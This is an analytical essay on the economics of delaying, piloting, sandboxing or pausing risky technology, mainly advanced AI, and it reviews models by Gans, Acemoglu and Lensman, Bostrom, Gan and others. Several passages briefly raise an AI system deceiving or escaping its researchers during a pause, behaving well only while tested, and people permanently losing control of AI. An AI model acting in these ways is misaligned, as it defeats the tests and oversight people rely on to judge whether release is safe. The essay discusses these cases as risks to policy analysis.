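*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares two ways economists measure this advantage. Environmental economists compare waiting and learning with waiting without learning. At a 10 percent chance of danger, these are worth 81 and 36, a difference of 45. Economists who study business investment compare being free to wait with having to decide now or never. These are worth 81 and 40, a difference of 41. The environmental measure can be positive even when people shouldn't wait. At a 1 percent chance of danger, waiting and learning is worth 4.5 more than waiting without learning, but going ahead at once is better than either.

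All of this assumes that the information will arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that people gain nothing by delaying if they can't learn what they don't know. When they can, the size of the gain is an empirical question.

### When people have to begin to find out

In 1981 the economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman studied research, development and exploration projects in which people pay for one stage at a time, learn something about the final benefit from each stage, and can stop whenever the prospects look bad. They showed that it can make sense to begin such a project even if carrying it through to the end would lose money on average.

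A hypothetical tunnel will be worth 100 when it is finished. The first stretch costs 20 to dig and shows what kind of rock lies ahead. The rest will cost 40 if the rock is soft and 160 if it is hard, and both are equally likely. Builders who commit to the whole tunnel expect to spend 120 and lose 20. Builders who dig the first stretch and continue only through soft rock gain 10 on average, because they pay 20 for an even chance of making 60.

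In a 1993 study of investments with uncertain costs, Robert Pindyck made a related distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, and only doing the project resolves it. The other kind is about outside costs, such as wages and the price of steel, which change whether or not anyone builds. Uncertainty about outside costs is a reason to wait, much as in Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example, but technical uncertainty is a reason to start, because the early work also provides information. Pindyck applied his model to nuclear power plants, whose builders faced both kinds. They couldn't be sure how hard a plant would be to build until they tried, and new regulations could change its cost at any time.

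This work gives the practice argument a positive reason to begin, which it had lacked, but that reason depends on being able to stop. The tunnel builders can lose no more than 20 if they give up after the first stretch. If digging that stretch could also cause a disaster costing 500, the project would no longer be worth starting once the chance of disaster reached about 2 percent.

### What a pilot is worth

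Now suppose the earlier project has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, so that it is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −500 with probability 0.2. People could go ahead, wait a year, or run a pilot at a tenth of the full size and then decide. Assume for now that the pilot always reveals whether the project is safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 80 − 100 | −20 |
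| Wait, if the year reveals the truth | 0.9 × 80 | 72 |
| Wait, if the year reveals nothing | People give up the project | 0 |
| Pilot, if its losses are a tenth of the full ones | 8 − 10 + 72 | 70 |
| Pilot, if it can cause the whole disaster | 8 − 100 + 72 | −20 |

If people would learn the truth anyway, they should wait, although the pilot is almost as good. If waiting would teach them nothing, they have to choose between the pilot and giving up. Let f be the share of the full loss that a dangerous pilot would cause. The pilot is worth 80 − 100f, so it is better than giving up if f is less than 0.8.

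That limit is high because the disaster in this example is only five times as large as the benefit. If the disaster were ten times worse, at 5,000, the limit on f would fall to 8 percent. A pilot whose losses scaled with its size would then have to be less than about 8 percent of full size, so even a one-tenth pilot would be too dangerous.

A pilot can also miss the danger. Let s be the chance that a pilot of a dangerous project reveals the danger, and suppose people carry out the full project whenever the pilot looks safe. The pilot is then worth 90s − 100f − 10. If it confines the loss to a tenth (f = 0.1), it is worth 70 when it always reveals the danger, 25 when it does so half the time, and −2 when it does so a fifth of the time. People often make a pilot safer by making it smaller, but a smaller pilot may reveal less, as in the proposed tests of solar geoengineering, so they can't choose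 f and s separately.

People may also learn slowly while they wait. If they wait until they learn the truth, and have a 10 percent chance of learning it each year, the wait is worth about 38. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the wait is worth about 7. Even very slow learning is better than none in this example, because the project can't hurt anyone during the wait and the only loss is the delay in the benefit. A long wait would be worth less if there were a background risk.

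The investor Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, analysed a similar choice for a company that can install an AI system now, try it on a small scale, or wait. The pilot is better than waiting when its lessons are worth more than it costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both piloting and waiting more attractive, since the company can install the system if AI improves a lot and do without it otherwise. But Tewari assumes that the company can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent, which is usually true of office software but not of a pilot that might cause the whole disaster.

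### If time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove harmful. They assumed that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may be coming, meaning that the new technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. If it comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Some of these sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up AI language models even after finding that they harmed students'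 learning.

Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the estimated chance that it is. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average. If nothing has gone wrong, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years, 3 percent after 40 and 1 percent after 60. People learn how safe the technology already was, but nothing in the model makes it safer.

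A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. The expected loss falls as people become more confident, and the gain rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first and the most dangerous last. Switching is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

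In the example, half of the sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years, even though the technology is more useful.

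Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A technology that improves faster would do more damage if it proved harmful. Its benefits also lie further in the future, when it will be much more powerful, so a short delay matters less. Only the dangerous sectors should wait longer for the faster technology. By their formula, the first sectors to adopt should take it up after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one.

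They also found that private companies would switch too early, because companies bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector could correct this if regulators knew how much harm to expect there. With less information, regulators could ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others.

Much of the case for delay comes from the model's assumption that people would discover the danger on the same date whether every sector used the technology or none did. That is plausible for a flaw that researchers could find by studying the technology, but not for a harm that appears only when millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more or put them in greater danger, and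 suggest that future work examine experiments in a few sectors.

Society survives the disaster in their model. Some sectors go back to the old technology, and the rest keep producing despite the damage. Yet they got the initial 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could go back to the old technology. The 40 and 60 years usefully illustrate how the model works, but they are not a good guide to how long people should take over a technology that might kill everyone.

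### If only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025). In his model, people learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to find out. If it is harmful, full use for one period always exposes the harm, and half use exposes it half the time.

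Suppose each of the model's two periods is a year, and full use of the technology brings 100 a year if it is harmless and loses 500 a year if it is harmful, with a 20 percent chance of harm. If regulators can withdraw the technology after the first year, they should allow full use straight away. The first year is worth −20 on average, but regulators learn from it whether to continue, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72. The total is 52, whereas waiting would be worth nothing because nobody would learn anything.

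In general, let b be the yearly benefit, d the yearly damage before subtracting the benefit, μ the chance of harm and δ the value of a result next year compared with today. Full use is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. In the example b is 100 and d is 600, so full use has positive value if the chance of harm is below about 28 percent. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 17 percent. The chance to learn therefore makes regulators less cautious here, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's case it made people more cautious.

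The result changes if regulators can allow more use in the second year but can't reduce it. With a 15 percent chance of harm, regulators who expect to learn nothing would allow full use from the start, but those who expect to learn should begin at about 57 percent. With an 18 percent chance of harm, regulators who expect to learn nothing would refuse, but those who expect to learn should begin at about 45 percent of full use. With a 20 percent chance of harm, even regulators who expect to learn should not begin. These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript. Some of the manuscript's thresholds contain algebraic errors, but these don't change the direction of his results.

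Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because people can study the technology without releasing it. His comparison shows how the prospect of learning changes what regulators should do in the first year:

| How people learn | If they can reverse the use | If they can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Allow more use | Allow less if they would otherwise have begun; allow some if they would otherwise have refused, unless the danger is too great |
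| In the lab | No change | Allow less if they would otherwise have begun; no change if they would otherwise have refused |

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when conditions outside the laboratory will be similar, as they often are for medicines and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, AI might discourage students by making it harder for teachers to assess their work, but later give the same students better ways to learn. A short trial might detect the discouragement but miss the later benefit.

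This is a good argument for learning by doing when the harms are those that mainly concern Gans, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. These harms could be serious, but regulators would usually still be able to respond. The argument is less convincing for harms that appear slowly. Regulators would have learned very little from a year of full use of DDT, for example. If a year of full use exposed a harm only 40 percent of the time, the value of going ahead in the numerical example would fall from 52 to −2.

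People may be able to switch a technology off on any ordinary day but not after it has gone wrong, because the harm has spread too far or has killed the people who would have acted. In Gans's model, such a technology is irreversible, so his strongest case for speed applies only where people can withdraw a technology after they discover the harm.

Gans suggests two ways to make a mistake easier to survive. Governments can prepare for the harm, for example by strengthening computer security. This also makes learning by doing less valuable, since discovering a smaller harm matters less. They can also pay for research on several designs of AI, so that people who find one design harmful have another to switch to.

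### Release, test or withdraw

Regulators can test a technology outside the laboratory without releasing it to everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes a sandbox, in which a limited number of people use a new AI system under supervision. The regulator first decides whether to release the system or test it. After a test, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or has it withdrawn.

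The harm to other people is proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. A larger test is more likely to reveal something, but each extra tester adds less than the one before. It follows that a system that looks too dangerous to release is always worth testing on somebody, if setting up the test costs nothing. The best number of testers is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

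up to a maximum of κ, the number needed to be sure of learning something. N is the whole population, and α, which is between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning grows with the size of the test. Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected net harm from one more tester today.

With a population of 100 million, κ of 10 million, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.1, the regulator should test the system on 2.5 million people, which gives a 50 percent chance of learning something. If the expected harm from each tester doubles and nothing else changes, the regulator should test it on only 625,000 people, and the chance falls to 25 percent.

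Guerreiro and his co-authors prefer limits on the number of users to taxes, because developers may honestly believe that their systems are safer than the regulator thinks. A developer who expects no harm won't worry about having to pay for it afterwards. A tax could in principle correct for this optimism, but unlike a limit on users, it would require the regulator to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers could pay less by pretending to be pessimists.

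Britain's financial regulator introduced a sandbox in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 other regulators have done the same. They also count Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a test of this sort. These examples show that sandboxes are practical, but not that they catch rare disasters. A fault that harms one user in ten million would probably not appear in a test on a few thousand.

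Their treatment of irreversible releases is too pessimistic about testing. They model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator has to decide using what it already knows. But even if nobody could undo a release to a thousand people, its results might persuade a regulator not to release the system to millions. Gans's version, in which use can grow but not shrink, allows for this.

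The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users is more important. Under it, a small enough test always limits the total harm, however large the harm per user, and a regulator is always there afterwards to read the results. But a single user could be enough to release an engineered virus. A sandbox for a system that could help with this would be worth no more than going ahead at once, like the pilot that can cause the whole disaster.

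### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in their model and assume that a company can increase the technology's scale but never reduce it. The company may know more about the danger than the regulator, and it is more eager to expand because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the project itself, using only what it knows. It sets the resulting scale as the maximum for each period and revises it as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing as long as it stays below the limit.

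The irreversible version of Gans's example, with a 15 percent chance of harm, shows how such a limit would work. Suppose that people might discover the harm within a year even if nobody used the technology, and that using it adds an independent chance of discovering it.

| Chance that a year exposes the harm without any use | Best limit for the first year |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 57 percent of full use |
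| 25 percent | 43 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent |
| 60 percent | No use |

If nobody has found any harm by the end of the year, the regulator raises the limit to full use. Otherwise the regulator leaves the limit where it is, because the first year's expansion is irreversible. The more people can learn by waiting, the less they should risk to learn by doing. A regulator who can't tell whether people will learn more by waiting or by doing therefore can't set the limit well.

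Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however keen it is to expand. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, and a speed limit never does worse than that plan. If a company so keen to expand stays below the limit, it must have a reason to be cautious, and that reason ought to worry everyone else even more, so society benefits from what the company knows without having to ask for it.

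They also proved that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only rule that both gives the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to change the rules may expand or hold back to influence the change. The proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, so it doesn't show that the limit would survive a government that gives in to lobbying.

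The guarantee holds when the regulator lacks information about the company, but not when it misjudges the technology. A regulator who believes that the chance of harm is 15 percent when the evidence supports 30 percent will set the limit too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the company and society agree on whether the technology is good or bad, and differ only in how much they gain or lose from it. A company that earned more from a harmful technology than from a harmless one might hurry when it ought to slow down, so society couldn't rely on its caution.

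Finally, they assume that harm starts at zero and grows smoothly with scale, so people can always keep it small by going slowly enough. This fits many technologies, but not one whose smallest working version could cause the whole disaster, after which there might be no regulator to revise the limit. Because starting slowly wouldn't make such a technology safe to learn from, the regulator has to decide whether to allow the first version at all, using only what people can learn without it.

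## How long to wait, and at what point to pause

People who can't safely learn from a small version of a project may still be able to make the full version safer by preparing, but they then have to choose when to launch it. A short calculation gives the best launch date and shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree by decades about how long to wait.

### When another year stops helping

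Let p be the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe, and suppose preparation reduces p at a rate r a year. Let b be the background risk, which here means the chance per year that something else kills the people who are waiting. If a successful launch would end the background risk, people who launch after t years come through with probability

e^(−bt) × (1 − p),

where p is the risk that remains when they launch. Another year of preparation lowers p by about r × p. But there is a chance b that people won't survive that year, and they would then miss a launch that had a 1 − p chance of success. They should therefore keep waiting as long as r × p is greater than b × (1 − p), which is the same as

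p > b/(b + r).

Bostrom credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. The model gives a level of risk at which to launch, so the launch date depends on how quickly people reduce the risk to that level.

The table covers the project with a 20 percent risk, assuming preparation reduces that risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. It compares a civilisation that has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year with a person who has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which corresponds to about 40 more years of life.

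| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance that the civilisation comes through | Chance that the person comes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 7% | 92% | 72% |
| 20 | 3% | 95% | 59% |
| 30 | 1% | 96% | 47% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 94% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90% | 8% |

The civilisation should wait about 30 years, until the launch risk is about 1 percent. The person can accept a launch risk of up to 20 percent, so their best time to launch is now. Both face the same project and benefit from the same safety work, but the person is 25 times as likely as the civilisation to die in any given year.

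The right value of b therefore depends on whose survival the decision-makers care about. A government might care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of losing a major war, then under the same rule it would launch after about eight years, at a risk of 9 percent.

Nobody knows humanity's background risk well. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, built its own model of the choice between AI risk and other risks, using a survey from a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with advanced AI accounting for 5 of those percentage points. The other 14 points correspond to a constant risk of about 0.18 percent a year over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. At that rate, the best wait for the 20 percent project would be 24 years. The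 participants were guessing, and they had chosen to attend a conference on such risks, so the true figure could be much lower.

If humanity faced only the natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, it should wait about 98 years. That is only four times as long as the wait under the survey's estimate, though the background risk is some 1,500 times smaller. The wait isn't longer because by then so little launch risk is left that further safety work can hardly reduce it.

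### When waiting improves nothing

If neither preparation nor the passage of time makes the launch safer, r is zero. The limit b/(b + r) is then 100 percent, so no launch risk is high enough to justify a delay. People who intend to launch eventually should do so at once, because each year of waiting only adds background risk.

This is the practice argument in mathematical form, including its choice between launching now and never launching. Launching now scores higher only because the formula assigns no value to a life in which the launch never happens.

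Preparation might also help up to a point and then stop. Suppose it can bring the 20 percent risk down towards 8 percent but never below. With a floor of f, the rule becomes

p > (b + r × f)/(b + r).

The civilisation in the example should then wait about 26 years and launch at a risk of 8.9 percent. It would have an 89 percent chance of surviving, compared with 80 percent if it launched immediately. Waiting longer would be a mistake, even though the risk is still far from acceptable by many standards.

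### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live, and on that basis argues that very long delays could be worthwhile. If people could flourish for a billion years after a successful launch, a year's delay would lose one billionth of that future. Cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would save one hundredth of it on average, so the reduction would be worth up to ten million years of delay.

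This is the longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point, and people would rarely need to wait that long. It also assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would almost certainly die out long before ten million years had passed. The best wait for the 20 percent project would still be about 30 years, even for someone who cared equally about every future generation.

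Waits of thousands of years make sense only if the background risk is tiny and safety work is very slow. If preparation reduced the launch risk by only 0.1 percent of its value each year, and humanity faced only natural extinction risk, humanity should wait about 5,200 years. Someone who wants a wait that long also has to believe that humanity will keep up the safety work for longer than any institution has lasted.

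### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people already alive and recommends much shorter waits. His limit of about 97 percent comes from comparing 40 more years of life with 1,400. It would rise to 98.6 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. To find the best date, let b be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40) and c the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). The average number of years people can expect if they launch after t years is

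(1 − e^(−bt))/b + e^(−bt) × (1 − p)/c.

The first part is the years they live while waiting, and the second is the years they gain if they survive both the wait and the launch. They should launch once p has fallen to (b − c)/(b + r), according to Bostrom's formula for the best date. This value is almost the same as the earlier limit because c is small. The table gives some of the resulting delays.

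| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

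(For an initial risk of 95 percent and a yearly fall of 1 percent, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years. That seems to be a misprint, since his formula gives 31.)

Most of the delays are short. When safety work is fast, there is soon little risk left to remove, and when it is very slow, too many people would die during the wait. The longest delays occur only when safety work proceeds at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is very high.

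The wait that maximizes life expectancy can be short and still end in a dangerous launch. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is once it has fallen to about 19 percent, whether it began at 20 percent or at 99. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 69 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people would not call a project with risks this high ready.

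The results also depend on how people value distant years. Bostrom recalculates the delays with several adjustments, each added to the ones before. With a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, they give:

| How people value their years | Wait if the risk begins at 20% | Wait if it begins at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3 percent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
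| Life after success is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The 3 percent discount has a larger effect than this table suggests. It makes 1,400 expected years of life worth only about 33 years today, and 40 expected years worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching therefore drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The 97 percent figure thus depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the coming year.

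The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, someone with ten years left to live should launch once the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. If the risk began at 50 percent, the older person would want to wait four months and the younger one almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But a mistaken launch would also kill the young, who have not had the chance to live a normal lifespan.

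### Objections to the short waits

Readers of the 2026 paper objected most strongly to its leaving out future people. Many people alive today would be horrified if humanity died out, even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end. Bostrom does consider love of family, but he thinks its effects may roughly cancel out, since an old woman might accept a longer wait for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept a shorter one for hers. This is a reasonable answer about relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

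He has also said that he wouldn't endorse this standard as a complete view, and that it might be one of several considerations in a larger moral theory. That makes the paper easier to defend but less useful as a guide to when to launch, because even a modest concern for the future greatly changes the date. Suppose the risk begins at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. People who care only about their own lifespan should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at about 6 percent.

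Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom lets the launch risk represent the expected share of people who die. On the simplest calculation, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the second option, and anyone who cares at all about future generations has reason to think the first is worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

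He replied that the simple calculation concerns only life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that the two deals differ morally because killing people is not the same as allowing a technology to progress, and because the second deal leaves people with very unequal lives. His first reply is right, but with it he concedes the main point, that a launch can raise average life expectancy and still be wrong.

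Critics also said that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. For example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they might do best to launch in 50 years. Their risk of dying over those 50 years would be about the same as the risk they now face in less than ten. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables are most useful to people who think it unlikely.

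The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers feared that a few people might use AI to rule everyone else permanently, which could be worse than death for many of those ruled. Counting such outcomes would lower the acceptable launch risk by an amount that depends on how likely they are.

One reader worried that the wait would never end. If people repeated the calculation each year for a new population with 40 years left, they might always find that three more years were best. This would not happen in the model, because people launch once safety work has reduced the risk to a fixed level. Repeating the calculation at that point would give them no reason to wait longer. Bostrom does think real people might keep postponing, particularly if the decision always belonged to people who were neither old nor ill.

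### Waiting until the system exists

These calculations assume that safety work makes steady progress. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have built the system they want to make safe. He divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Until then, researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems, and they don't know exactly how the final system will be built.

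In Phase 2 the system exists, but developers hold it back. Researchers can run it under restrictions, look for ways it might fail, and use it to help with their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade in stages:

| Stage of Phase 2 | Progress in safety | Possible length |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Very fast, as researchers first examine the real system | Weeks to months |
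| 2b | Fast, but with the easiest problems solved | About a year |
| 2c | Similar to Phase 1 | Several years |
| 2d | Very slow, from basic research or new designs | Indefinite |

An invented example shows why this favours a short pause at the end. Suppose the launch risk is 30 percent when Phase 2 begins, and safety work reduces it at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve, and 10 percent a year after that. The risk is 17 percent after three months and 8 percent after fifteen. People with 40 years left should then launch, because at the slower rate waiting is only worthwhile for them while the risk is above 19 percent. If progress had been 10 percent a year throughout, they would have waited longer, four and a half years, and launched at a higher risk, 19 percent.

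People now alive can also have a reason to hurry through Phase 1. If they finished it a year sooner, they would lose a year of ordinary safety work and launch at a risk about 0.9 percentage points higher, but each of them would avoid a year with a 2.5 percent chance of dying. Bostrom sums up the advice to hurry first and pause near the end as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a civilisation with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the same hurry would not be worthwhile, because it would add 0.9 points of risk to avoid 0.1. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker than the case for pausing near the end, because it depends much more on counting only people now alive.

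The windfall is a form of learning by doing, since researchers get it by building the dangerous system. But they can build the system without releasing it, which weakens the practice argument if the unreleased system is safe to study. In the phase model, nearly all of the danger from the new system comes at the launch. If the system could escape or deceive the researchers during Phase 2, the pause would carry a danger that the calculation leaves out.

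Bostrom considers whether the world might become more dangerous just before the launch, for instance if weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons. He finds that doubling everyone's chance of death in Phase 2 would shorten the best pause only slightly, although a larger increase would shorten it more.

### Letting tests decide

People may not know the launch risk even once the system is finished. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the phase model. When Phase 2 begins, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run another test each time their work has removed a further fifth of the risk. A system with a launch risk of 20 percent fails a test 20 percent of the time, and one with a risk of 80 percent fails 80 percent of the time.

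Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. Ignoring improvements between tests, one pass would lower the estimate to about 20 percent and a second to about 12 percent. A failure on the first test would raise it to 80 percent. Such tests are good at identifying a terrible system but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because systems with those risks pass nine and eight times in ten, respectively.

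When tests are available, people choose a rule for responding to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. They launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the average delay is still short, usually a year or two for systems that were not very dangerous to begin with. The benefit of testing looks small in percentage terms, which he attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

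A good test would protect nobody if a company launched a system that had failed it, for instance because the company had promised investors a release date. The model also assumes that a safer system is always more likely to pass. If a system behaved well only because it was being tested, a run of passes would be much weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

### Danger before the launch

Gan's preprint models a period of AI development during which danger builds up. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project.

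The company's computing power doubles every six months. It uses half of it to improve its models, 5 percent to do safety research and the rest to serve customers. Better models also speed up the research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. The models pass through the upper half of the ability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

Gan calculates the value of pausing for a month as

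mA − w.

Here m is how much protection a month of safety research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of pausing while the current model stays in use. The new knowledge reduces all the later hazard, so a month's pause has a benefit of m × A, and the company should pause when this is greater than w. Like the earlier rule, this one compares the danger that safety work removes with the danger people face while doing it, but here the danger during the wait comes from the AI itself.

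At the start, A is 1.386 (a 75 percent chance of catastrophe), m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002. The pause is therefore worth about 0.117 a month. Pausing for a month would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent, and pausing for a year would cut it to 40 percent. Each further month helps a little less because the earlier ones have removed some of the hazard.

A later pause is worth less because standing still becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable, and because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, a pause does more harm than good after month 15.9. If the company moves the computing power it had been using to improve its models into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and a pause is useful until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, the cutoff comes earlier,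 at month 14.8.

Gan leaves out ordinary deaths during the pause, but including them would hardly change the result. A 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying adds about 0.002 to the monthly loss, compared with a gain of 0.117. These deaths would matter much more if AI were less dangerous. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and equally productive safety research, a month's pause at the start would still help someone with 40 years left. But it would harm someone with ten years left, who is more likely to die during that month than to be saved by the research.

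### An early pause or a later one

An early pause is less attractive if researchers would learn more from stronger models, or if some of what they learn from weak models stops being useful as the models improve. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing to safety work.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
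|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting the pause immediately is best, or very nearly as good as starting on the best date, unless both conditions hold. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. Poor transfer of knowledge increases the risk much more than bad timing does, since losing half of the early knowledge roughly doubles the chance of catastrophe after an immediate pause.

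By month 9.2 of the basic scenario, the models have covered less than a fifth of the range in ability, and about 94 percent of the full-speed hazard is still ahead. Bostrom would have developers pause after building the final system but before releasing it. In Gan's scenario that would be far too late, because most of the danger comes from building and using the last few generations of models.

The disagreement is therefore partly about when the danger arises. Developers lose little by building a system before pausing if it is harmless until they release it, and they gain a better subject for safety research. But if the danger grows with each new model, they need protection before they reach the most capable ones.

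The best time to pause also depends on how much more productive safety research becomes. In the table, it becomes at most three times as productive. Suppose instead that a company paused at month 15 and its researchers learned ten times as fast during the pause as they normally did at the start. One month of the pause would then remove about 0.56 of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary month at the start. A gain that large would justify a late pause even though the current model was already dangerous, provided that the company reached month 15 without a catastrophe. The company could also pause twice, but the total delay would be longer.

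An early pause may have political effects that neither calculation includes. Bostrom warns that people might conclude it had been pointless and be less willing to pause again when another pause would help more. If the pause is planned for later, the people in charge may not realise that the dangerous part has begun. A regulator who has promised a monthly ceiling on risk may not be free to choose the best month.

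### Stopping and slowing down

A complete pause and slower work can have different effects, even when they cause the same delay. Gan considers the extreme case in which safety research achieves nothing. If the company cuts the share of computing power it uses to improve its models from 50 to 7.7 percent, development takes 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. It rises because the slower schedule adds state hazard and the company learns nothing to offset it.

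A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in the same case. The company spends the year with its weakest model, which is fairly safe, while its supply of computing power keeps growing. The added computing power lets it move through the dangerous levels faster when it resumes. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 no longer lower the chance of catastrophe, because the model in use during the pause is by then too dangerous.

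Many people fear exactly this rush after a pause, so it is an odd reason to support one. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, since computing power and better methods could accumulate during the pause and AI could then advance too quickly for people to adapt. Gan's favourable result depends on step hazard not rising with speed. If it does rise, the rush could cancel the benefit of the pause or make the pause harmful. Limiting how fast companies could resume would reduce that danger, but they would then spend longer with the most capable models.

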